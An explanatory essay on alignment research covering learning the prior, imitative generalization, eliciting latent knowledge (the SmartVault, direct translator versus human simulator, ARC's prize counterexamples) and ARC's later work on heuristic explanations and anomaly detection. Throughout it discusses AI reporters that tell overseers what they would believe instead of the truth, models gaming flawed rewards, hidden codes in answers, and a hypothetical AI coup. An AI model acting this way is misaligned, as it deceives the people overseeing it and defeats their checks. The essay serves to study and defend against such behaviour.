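Another difficulty is that someone has to judge the whole of z to assign Prior(z), whereas a person labeling one photo may need only the few passages of z about similar-looking dogs. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined this difficulty in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), and *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains it at length.

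Suppose z contains 1,000 statements and people are 99% sure of each. If the statements are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they are all paraphrases of a single claim, it is 99%. The chance depends on how the statements are related, and people can think about only a few of them at once.

It would help if each statement depended on only a few others. Irving argues against this using a text-generating model whose internal codes vary smoothly. One code produces the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Moving from the first code to the second in tiny steps produces a long series of statements, each almost a paraphrase of the one before. Any statement can then be closely related to a huge number of others, with no natural boundary where the connection ends.

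Bowman and colleagues had already generated sentences along such paths with a real language model. In one case, the speaker can't do something in one sentence and can do it in the next. If z contained two contradictory statements, the probability that all of z is true would be zero.

People can't always work out how likely a set of statements is by judging small groups of them and combining the results. An example slightly adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die and three statements: the roll is 1 or 2, the roll is 1 or 3, and the roll is 2 or 3. Each statement has a probability of 1/2 and each pair has a probability of 1/4, but all three can't be true together. If the third statement is instead "the roll is 1 or 4", every statement and every pair has the same probability as before, but the chance that all three are true is 1/4. A dishonest debater could therefore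 show the judge the pairs from the impossible set and claim that the whole set is fairly likely.

The same trick works with larger groups. Irving and Shah hoped that someone could describe the sets of statements that cause trouble and perhaps show that an honest debater always has a short reply.

One of Barnes's readers had raised a similar objection, and someone replied under her post that people only need to judge whether a change to z makes it better or worse. Those judgments are enough to run a search, but whether a change is an improvement can depend on statements elsewhere in z that the judge hasn't seen. The same reader objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple claims. The reply was that no better prior is available than that of people with AI assistance, who could always adopt the network's prior if they thought it was better. But they would then also adopt any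 flaws in the network's prior.

Commenting on the *Notes*, Irving saw two ways to make such a system safe. The simplified probabilities might be accurate enough that safety margins could absorb the remaining error. Otherwise, developers would need a way to access the model's knowledge and restrict the model to acting on the parts people can interpret.

### Experiments on parts of the scheme

Nobody seems to have tested the whole scheme. In 2026 a commenter on Biddulph's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* called imitative generalization theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it. Several experiments do resemble parts of it.

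The closest match to the search is in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023). People saw a few numbers from a hidden set and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. Ellis had a language model propose up to 100 English descriptions of the set, then weighted each by a prior and by its fit to the numbers. Suppose the numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the set contains only numbers up to 100. Under Ellis's formula, these numbers are almost twice as likely if the set is "powers of two except 32" than if it is "powers of two", because the first set is smaller, so only the prior favours "powers of two".

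When Ellis adjusted the prior to match people's ratings, the system predicted the average ratings of eight participants very closely, including ratings it hadn't been fitted to. Descriptions in computer code did clearly worse than descriptions in English. A human-like prior also improved average accuracy on concept-learning tasks. So a prior over readable hypotheses can be learned from human judgements, at least for number sets and simple logical concepts. But Ellis was modelling how people learn, and used a program to check whether each number fitted a description, whereas Christiano's scheme would have people make such judgements.

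Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, study searches for the instructions, or prompts, that make a language model do best on a task. They argue that a preference for natural-sounding text acts as a prior and helps explain why such prompts keep working on new cases even when the search used little data. But natural-sounding instructions can still be false, so this prior is weaker than a human judgement of plausibility.

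In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared prompt search with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. They tested both on three tasks with flawed reward functions. One task rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. Prompt search found instructions that described this strategy in plain English. After another language model deleted those instructions, the model exploited the flaw less and did better by the standard the researchers cared about.

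If we treat the prompt as z, the experiment shows that a search over readable text can find much of what training would have put into the weights. It also supports two of the worries about text. No prompt fully matched reinforcement learning in two of the three tasks, and that sort of shortfall would make a scheme uncompetitive. In rare cases, a prompt encouraged the bad behaviour indirectly, so some of the behaviour remained after the deletions. Biddulph and Carroll used no human prior, and a language model followed the prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people could judge or use a z of this kind.

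### A model of the world without human concepts

When Christiano published the scheme, he thought it could resolve his own objection that amplification and debate miss the intuitive knowledge a network picks up from data. He knew of no remaining obstruction to those methods that looked fatal, but he stressed that this was far from a convincing case that they would work. By March 2021 he had a failure story for imitative generalization.

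In the story, an AI learns to predict video by simulating the world as atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and it has a simple recipe for reading the recorded video out of the simulation. It never needs to learn which atoms make up a person, a camera or a computer.

Imitative generalization would look for a z that lets people make the same predictions. Suppose that a description of the atoms and the recipe loses 1,000 bits for prior plausibility, and that people who follow it lose another 500 bits on the video, for a total score of −1,500. Adding a glossary that connects the atoms to people and cameras would lose another 200 bits without improving the predictions, because the recipe already gives every pixel. The score would fall to −1,700, so the search leaves the glossary out. People can then predict exactly what the camera will show, but they can't tell whether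 someone has tampered with it.

Christiano dropped this version because no computer can simulate every atom of a world that contains that computer. Any real AI has to reason about at least some of the world at a higher level than atoms.

But the rougher concepts don't have to be human ones. They could be lower-level than the ones people use, or alien and easier to compute with. A glossary would still make z longer without improving the fit, so the search would still drop it. Christiano thought this could probably happen, so by his own standard he had to repair the scheme or replace it.

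No one in the story is deceptive. The people judge honestly, the models imitate them correctly, and the search finds the highest-scoring z. The problem is that the formula rewards z for predicting the data, but people also need z to describe things the data don't show. Matching a model's concepts to human ones, known as ontology identification, became central to ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

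## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as a research problem of its own. The problem is to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. For example, a model that correctly predicts what a hacked camera will show must have represented the hacking somewhere in its calculations, but the video it predicts won't show what really happened.

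### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and a lot of machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI runs it. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes the latest video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that will follow. Like the planner in *My research methodology*, the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest.

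It can therefore fail in the same way, by swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. Sophisticated enough plans may defeat the extra sensors, and the owners would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

It would be simpler to ask the AI whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If it honestly answered no, people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Developers therefore add a reporter, a second output of the predictor that answers questions in ordinary language and can draw on the predictor's internal calculations. They don't know the right answers in hard cases, so they can only train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it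 stays honest on the hard ones.

Borderline cases don't count, as in the builder-and-breaker game. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but the answer is less clear if someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, Cotra explained that the method of theft can be beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

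In another example, about explanations, tiny machines have taken over part of Bob's brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and the machines make him say 7. The reporter may attribute this to chance, since people had no better explanation to begin with. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and the machines make Bob say "Paris", the reporter must not claim that he answered from memory.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows". A clear case of unreported knowledge would be a predictor that gets the video right because some feature of its computation tracks the missing diamond, while its reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.

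### Two reporters with the same training score

In the Bayes-net test case, the predictor sets the variables for the first part of the video and the planned actions, computes the probabilities of all the other variables, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. People also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

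A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one that contains the diamond and reports which human category that point belongs to. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

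| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data leave out cases like the hacked camera, because people would label them wrongly. On the remaining cases, the two reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. Which one training finds therefore depends on the learner's prior, which Christiano and colleagues call "inductive bias". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip.

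Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, which copies them and so scores better than the direct translator. If developers need a billion labels, an error rate of one in a billion still leaves about one mistake. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. They treat label errors as the lesser problem, because the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

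If an honest and a dishonest reporter fit the training data equally well, the prior may well favour the dishonest one, since pleasing the trainer may be simpler than answering honestly, as Christiano had argued in *Inaccessible information*. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), he gives an illustrative case in which the predictor's model of the world takes a trillion bits and already covers people and the training process. Looking up which answer will go into the training set might then take only 1,000 more bits, while rules for describing the model's contents in words might take 10,000. A prior that weights programs by shortness would then favour the dishonest reporter by 2^9,000 to 1.

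This version of the problem assumes that the predictor already models people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano drops that assumption. If people's picture of the world is fairly simple, a reporter might need fewer bits to encode that whole picture than to map the predictor's alien concepts onto it. He called the argument "kind of shaky" and wanted to test it on specific examples. The ELK report still concentrates on the version without that assumption, because it assumes less about the predictor.

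### Better training data

One way to break the tie is to find cases that would fool an observer but that developers can still label correctly. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels what really happened. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will give the wrong answer and lose points.

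But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows, such as a quirk of transistors that can be used to corrupt a computer's memory.

People could learn more physics, and AI assistants trained by amplification or debate could help. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that those methods produce honest assistants. Even so, training a network directly may take fewer resources than any process people can follow for acquiring some kinds of knowledge. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Assistants able to teach people everything the predictor has learned might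 then need too many resources for the scheme to stay competitive. A reporter could get a perfect score by simulating people who are as well informed as the available resources allow, and it would still fail to mention whatever those people don't understand.

Imitative generalization would search for the missing knowledge directly, but the best model of the world it finds may have no variable for a diamond or a robber. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code for a simulation of our universe, with software that renders the simulation as video. People might take only a few years to recognise themselves and their belongings in the code, whereas discovering the same physics unaided would have taken tens of thousands. A match between the code and familiar things might seem obviously right once someone found it, but the builder has to describe how people would recognise the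 right match for any model they might be given. Christiano and colleagues had no such description.

Other researchers proposed getting better observations by hiding some sensors from the predictor, or by having the AI design experiments to reveal tampering after the fact. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that a human simulator could predict the readings of hidden sensors too, especially if it can infer where people would have put them. The experiments might themselves do the tampering they appear to reveal.

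Flagging any state of the vault from which a short series of actions produces evidence of tampering could fail, because an untouched vault may be closer to such evidence than a tampered one. Suppose that tampering which took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose, as in an example of ARC's with slightly different numbers. After 2,100 steps of tampering, the evidence is 200 steps away. In an untouched vault, an AI could tamper from scratch in 110 steps and expose its own work in one more, so the untouched vault would look more suspicious. ARC claims only that such situations are possible, which is enough for a failure story, and does not estimate how likely they are.

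### Ontology identification

All these counterexamples rely on a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and people's. A model's ontology, here, is the set of things it treats the world as being made of. Christiano and colleagues use the name "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor just reasons within a model of the world, and the difficulty is matching that model to the human one. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with working on the problem long before they did.

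The usual example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for building examples but don't expect it to happen. An AI could also work at a higher level than people do, and forecast events using sociological principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's reasoning don't correspond to anything a person would call a concept. In 2021, large language models already contained much computation that nobody could interpret, and it was unclear whether larger models would be easier or harder to understand.

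A full solution to ELK would also have to work for predictors that run their own searches or learning processes. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much of the difficulty came from such predictors, and thought ontology identification might be anywhere from 5% to 50% of what remained.

### Penalties on the reporter

If the two reporters behave identically in training, developers have to separate them by how they work inside. The usual method is to add a penalty, or regulariser, to the training objective:

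total loss = errors on the training questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two reporters make equally few errors, training should select the one with the smaller penalty. In effect, developers are choosing a different prior for the reporter, and they need one that favors the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which answers honestly, because it needs only a definition of each concept, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world. But the simulator's size depends only on that human model, while the translator grows with the predictor, so the penalty could favour the simulator if the predictor is large enough.

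Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life. The predictor tracks individual cells, but people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. From these counts they infer objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only needs rules for how the objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator gets the smaller penalty.

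**Computation time.** The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator may only need to look up the answer. A human simulator has to reason from the video to the conclusion a human would reach each time. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, answering even a simple question might involve a large share of them, while simulating human reasoning on the training questions might be easy.

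Some real-world problems, such as breaking a code, are extremely hard to reason through, but both reporters might fail on them, so neither would have an advantage. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample much less decisive than the others. They could not rule out a clever set of training questions on which honesty is the fastest policy.

**Dependence on later variables.** The predictor works out events in the vault before it works out how they will look on camera. A direct translator needs only the events, but a human simulator needs the predicted video. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake picture that later rips. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, whereas the human simulator can't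 answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the picture rips.

The breaker replies with a scenario in which a more careful thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe can now report that the diamond is safe. It is faster than an honest reporter, but it is wrong whenever the thief takes the diamond.

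Developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor, and the translator's answers would become nonsense if developers rearranged that predictor's variables, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The penalty would offset some of the disadvantage of the translator's length, because a description of how to translate a predictor also partly describes the predictor.

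Christiano had shown how this might work in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. Let N be the trillion bits that describe the world. The system has an honest output costing 10,000 bits and an output that predicts human answers costing 1,000. Developers specify these two and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. They then fill in the other half, keeping only versions in which both outputs agree on the training data. If only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people has them using language correctly, the requirement to agree saves 10,000 bits. The total is:

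(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

A dishonest reporter on its own also takes N + 1,000 bits, so honesty no longer has a disadvantage or an advantage. To give it an advantage, Christiano proposed adding questions that ordinary labellers get wrong and a more careful process gets right. Under what he called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions", the dishonest systems that still fit the data then need at least 1,000 bits more than the honest one. He doubted that many of the details would last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up post written after work with him, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

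The counterexample in the ELK report is a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to one particular predictor, and gives nonsensical answers if it isn't. It works with only that predictor, so it escapes the penalty. It has to contain a description of the predictor, but the description could be short if the predictor follows a few simple laws, as in a simulation of physics.

A human simulator's reports may be inconsistent with each other because it makes up a convincing story for each case separately. Suppose some innocent-looking action gives a 49% chance of successful tampering and, independently, a 1% chance of actually stopping the thief. The camera will then show a safe diamond about half the time. People don't understand the action and consider both events equally unlikely, so whenever they see a safe diamond, they give each explanation a probability of about half. Averaged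 over all cases, the human simulator therefore reports roughly a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the vault stopped the thief.

It will also report that the two almost never happen together, because either one is enough to explain the video. If they were independent, they would happen together about 6% of the time. People who compared many answers could notice this pattern and penalise it without knowing what the action does.

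A more complex dishonest reporter could anticipate the check and add false correlations to cancel the ones that would expose it. Christiano and colleagues suspected that it could do this with little extra work, but called their argument for this "very far from watertight". They were most excited about a vaguer proposal, which would compare the reasons the two reporters' answers are consistent. ARC's later work on explanations takes up that idea.

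### The link to the malign prior

ELK belongs to a line of work that began, according to Christiano and colleagues, with Christiano's worry that training a network could produce an agent inside it, "a competent consequentialist". This led him to imitative generalization, a way to learn what the agent knows without training the agent itself. Ontology identification then emerged as the most obvious difficulty, since people who had the agent's model of the world might still be unable to use it.

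Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) also addresses priors explicitly. According to a footnote in the ELK report, the main purpose of imitative generalization is to combine the efficiency of neural network training with "something closer to the human prior". In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano contrasts a human prior over translations with the neural network's, then sets the human prior aside and tries to improve the network's.

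The ELK report does not mention the malign universal prior, but there is indirect evidence of a connection. *Better priors as a safety problem* cites the 2016 argument and recommends learning the prior from people, and the ELK report says that a closely related proposal led to ontology identification. It is reasonable to infer that the malign-prior argument helped set the direction of the research. The evidence does not show that ELK is an attempt to solve the malign-prior problem, or that it depends on the argument being right.

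The reasoning is similar in both cases. Two hypotheses fit all the data people can check, and the simpler one gives false answers elsewhere. In the 2016 argument, the agents' output channel is easier to specify than a camera on Earth. In the 2021 posts, the answers people would give are easier to specify than an honest translation. This comparison is also an inference. An important difference is that a human simulator has no plan to betray anyone when it gets the chance. It applies the same procedure to every question, and that procedure gives wrong answers when the video is misleading.

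Christiano makes a similar distinction in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He says gaming the training objective is closely related to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to gain influence later. But he often has in mind models that aim at a good score for its own sake, and he thinks the idea of gaming the objective makes sense without defining an optimiser. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* advises entrants not to worry about predictors that originally learned anything more complicated than straightforward inference, because ELK already seems hard without that complication. Even if a network's prior were proven to contain no hostile agents, training could still favour the human simulator over the direct translator.

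An appendix returns to agents by considering predictors that learn or search internally. Suppose a predictor trains a small model to simulate some objects quickly. That inner model has latent knowledge too, so the reporter has to solve a smaller ELK problem inside the predictor. It might do so dishonestly, by training an inner reporter to say what a human would say. Developers could use imitative generalization to point people to the inner model, require the system to supply evidence that its answers are honest, or hope that a good enough penalty also works on the inner problem. Christiano and colleagues had "very little idea" how hard this would be.

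In 2022 Christiano described aligning a search inside a model as very similar to aligning the training process outside it, with two added difficulties. The outer training has to reward the model for aligning its inner search, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He saw no reason why either difficulty should be fatal, but thought the second was hard to discuss without a more definite scheme.

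A solution to ELK might help against a treacherous agent. Christiano and colleagues imagine developers training an AI called Cakey to bake delicious cakes. Cakey eventually launches a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes full marks. They would instead use imitative generalization to extract Cakey's knowledge, and ELK to connect that knowledge to facts such as whether people are alive. People could then score possible futures and train a new AI on the scores. The new AI might still behave well only during training. But preventing that, like solving ELK, requires a penalty that favours an honest policy over a dishonest one with the same score, so the same techniques might apply.

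### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published, but it didn't have to solve ELK. The top prize was for an idea that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, it had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won a $50,000 prize. ARC was impressed by the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

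ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into families and gave a counterexample to each. The table covers most of the ones that needed a new counterexample.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in details that nobody can check |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly | Small changes in the world shouldn't change the facts much | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning |
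| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter loses what it needs to predict people | The best compression may itself simulate a human |
| Edit the predictor so that one answer changes, then check the others | Only a true translation should give sensible results | The reporter treats the edit as a coded message and makes up answers to match |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors | Each one needs only a small update to stay honest | The predictor adopts a new way of predicting, for which simulating people is simpler |

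The proposal to penalise abrupt changes in a model's answers came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round. A series of thefts illustrates the idea. In each theft, the robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt and half a second in the second, and the time keeps halving. On the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of video. Little has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator's answers hardly change. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts, but that it is safe in the tenth.

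Defining a small change in the world is hard when developers see only the predictor's internal numbers. ARC had not found a definition under which the translator reliably changes less than the human simulator.

The compression proposal came closest to withstanding the counterexamples. The simplest version of its counterexample requires listing every possible world to work out what a human would believe, and ARC was not sure that anything like it was computationally feasible. The results post also rejects the suggestion of training several reporters and keeping the ones that agree. If the prior favours human simulators, most of the reporters will be human simulators and will agree with one another. A later reviewer of ARC's announcement still considered ELK an open problem, and valued the contest for showing people how quickly or slowly such research moves.

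### What good average results would leave open

Christiano and colleagues also wrote that if they had to use a powerful AI with little preparation, they would train a varied set of reporters, with different data and combinations of penalties, and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely failed by imitating people. A reporter that gives a warning people would not have given is therefore probably right, even if the other reporters disagree. This works only if at least one reporter detects the problem, and it fails if developers reward reporters for being alarming or disagreeing.

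They thought this might well work in practice for ontology identification, but that without more research it would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run their own internal searches.

Experiments could show which penalties help. Christiano and colleagues would have liked to train reporters on labels from poorly informed people and test them on unseen labels from better-informed overseers. Suppose a reporter in such a test catches 99.9% of plans that fake the video. If the AI considers a million plans and 1,000 of them are fakes, the reporter misses one, which is an error rate of one in a million on randomly sampled plans. But the AI searches for the best-looking video, so it will choose the missed fake if that looks better than any genuine video.

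Even a perfect score would not show that a reporter is saying what the model knows. The overseers have to know the answers to mark the test, so a reporter that simulates the overseers would also pass. ARC gives essentially this reply to contestants who proposed training on a sequence of better and better human judges. The reporter might learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than any in the training data, and that judge could still miss some kinds of tampering.

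Researchers could naturally try looking inside the network instead. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, they could read it directly. They would still have to check that it wasn't tracking whether a person would think the diamond was there, perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons. Christiano and colleagues regard this approach as practical for simple concepts. In the hard cases, a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself, and researchers can easily see the structure they are looking for when it isn't there. To choose between interpretations, they would need the same kinds of penalties and consistency checks they need for a reporter.

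## ARC's later work: explaining a network instead of choosing its prior

Christiano and colleagues designed each penalty in the ELK report to make training favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but they found a counterexample to each. Under ARC's later approach, researchers would instead accept whatever network training produces and work out why it behaves as it does. They would use that explanation to predict the network's behaviour in situations nobody has tested, then train it further to improve the predicted behaviour.

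In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, contrasts ARC's approach with the usual one. Developers usually optimise a network's performance on the training data, then adjust the architecture, the regulariser or the order of the data so that the network also behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants a training objective that directly measures what the network would do in conditions that can't be staged in a laboratory. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game their training. A bad prior would then matter much less, because developers could detect and correct its results.

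### Heuristic explanations

In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is on its pedestal. After a thief hacks the camera, it still shows a diamond, but because of the hack. A developer who could tell these reasons apart would not need a reporter that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones.

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the plan for solving ELK requires a formal definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations for important behaviours, and a way to test whether a new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives. ARC had some intuition for why the definition and the test should be possible, but no simple argument that finding explanations was tractable, so it considered this step the main technical risk.

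These explanations would be mathematical. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for neural networks. A heuristic explanation estimates a quantity without proving the estimate correct, usually by assuming that events are independent until someone points out a connection.

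ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and each input is a fair coin flip. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both being 1, so presuming the pairs are independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because x₂ belongs to both pairs and only three inputs need to be 1. An estimator given this information can correct its answer.

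The explanation of a large network might be as long and unreadable as the network itself, so an algorithm would have to use it. This avoids a problem with imitative generalization, which required people to understand z to judge it.

Nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal definition. One principle is that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. If someone could tell in advance that an estimate was too high, the estimator should have lowered it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* examines accuracy conditions meant to express this principle. ARC's researchers ran into barriers even with small, simple sets of arguments, rejected the conditions and left the question open.

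### The no-coincidence principle

The plan also assumes that explanations exist. According to the no-coincidence principle, if a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely under a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. ARC relates the idea to a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asks why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true.

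A reversible circuit never sends two inputs to the same output, so it only rearranges them. With five input bits, there are 32 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to rearrange them. If a circuit of apparently random gates returned every input unchanged, nobody would attribute this to chance. They would look for a pattern, and might find that the second half of the circuit undoes the first.

Heuristic arguments can be wrong. The principle only requires that when one fails, a better argument explains the failure. For example, a simple argument that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two) treats the primality of n and of n + 2 as independent. They are not quite independent, since if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too, but a revised argument can account for this.

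ARC also hoped that explanations would not be much longer than the facts they explain. The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for this hope. The conjecture is that for every side length divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

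### Estimating rare catastrophes

One use for explanations is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests. In ARC's scheme, developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several AI systems that investigate each output at length. They then search for kinds of input that trigger the detector while training the model not to trigger it. Both the search and the training require an estimate of how often the detector would be triggered, and random testing is a very slow way to get one if catastrophes are rare.

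Suppose the alarm sounds only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then one in 10¹⁸. Measuring this probability directly would take around 10¹⁸ random tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

ARC tested low probability estimation in small language models. A method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than naive sampling, but no better than red-teaming, which searches for inputs that cause the rare behaviour. Red-teaming should fail in principle in some cases. For example, a model might turn dangerous only when it sees the prime factors of a particular number that nobody can factor, so testers could not construct that input.

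Low probability estimation can address part of ELK. Christiano imagines using an estimator to judge how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over. It would not jump if the takeover could go undetected in that investigation, so he would also ask what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but they could still miss a theft that leaves no evidence.

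### Detecting the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for that remaining case. In Filan (2023), an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, the aim is to notice strange events inside a network that may signal a treacherous turn, without knowing in advance what the bad behaviour looks like. As ARC later described the plan, developers would:

1. Build a catastrophe detector that the model can fool only by deliberately trying to.
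2. Find an explanation of why the detector is usually silent on the training data.
3. Flag any new input on which the detector is silent for some other reason.
4. Train the model to avoid both alarms and flags.

In symbols, training minimises the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)}

Here C(M(x)) is 1 if the detector classifies the model's output on input x as catastrophic, and A(x) is 1 if the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. When nobody touches the diamond, both are 0. If someone steals it in plain view, C is 1. If a hacked camera hides the theft, C is 0 but A should be 1, so the model is penalised in both cases. The developers do not have to define "diamond" or understand how the hack works.

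*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* also mentions safe distillation, an alternative for cases where developers have a formal specification of what they want the model to reveal.

It is hard to decide what counts as a different reason. A new brand of light bulb changes how the camera comes to show the diamond, and a detector that flagged every such change would be useless. One ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most. Michael Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but ARC has mostly put it aside while trying to explain why models perform well at all.

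### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three posts about the obstacles. ARC recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand objections to its plans. Matolcsi describes the search for explanations as a second training process alongside the model's own. It gradually improves an explanation according to some measure of quality, until it has used up the computing budget that the model's developers can provide.

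Some regularities in a network's behavior have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would have to cover the 2008 election and everything that led to it, none of which is in the network's weights. Researchers therefore have to treat the pattern as a brute fact about the training text. But if they can treat any pattern this way, they can also assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and then the explanation reveals nothing about deception.

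Even where explanations exist, the search could use its compute on the wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between these facts. By most measures, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that just lists them. A search that rewarded this would be looking for Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned. That could take far more compute than training the model, and the search might run out before it reached the parts of the model that could contain deception.

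ARC hoped that a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector could direct the search. Researchers would start from the detector's alarm and trace back to the parts of the model that affect it. Matolcsi knew of no actual plan for doing this.

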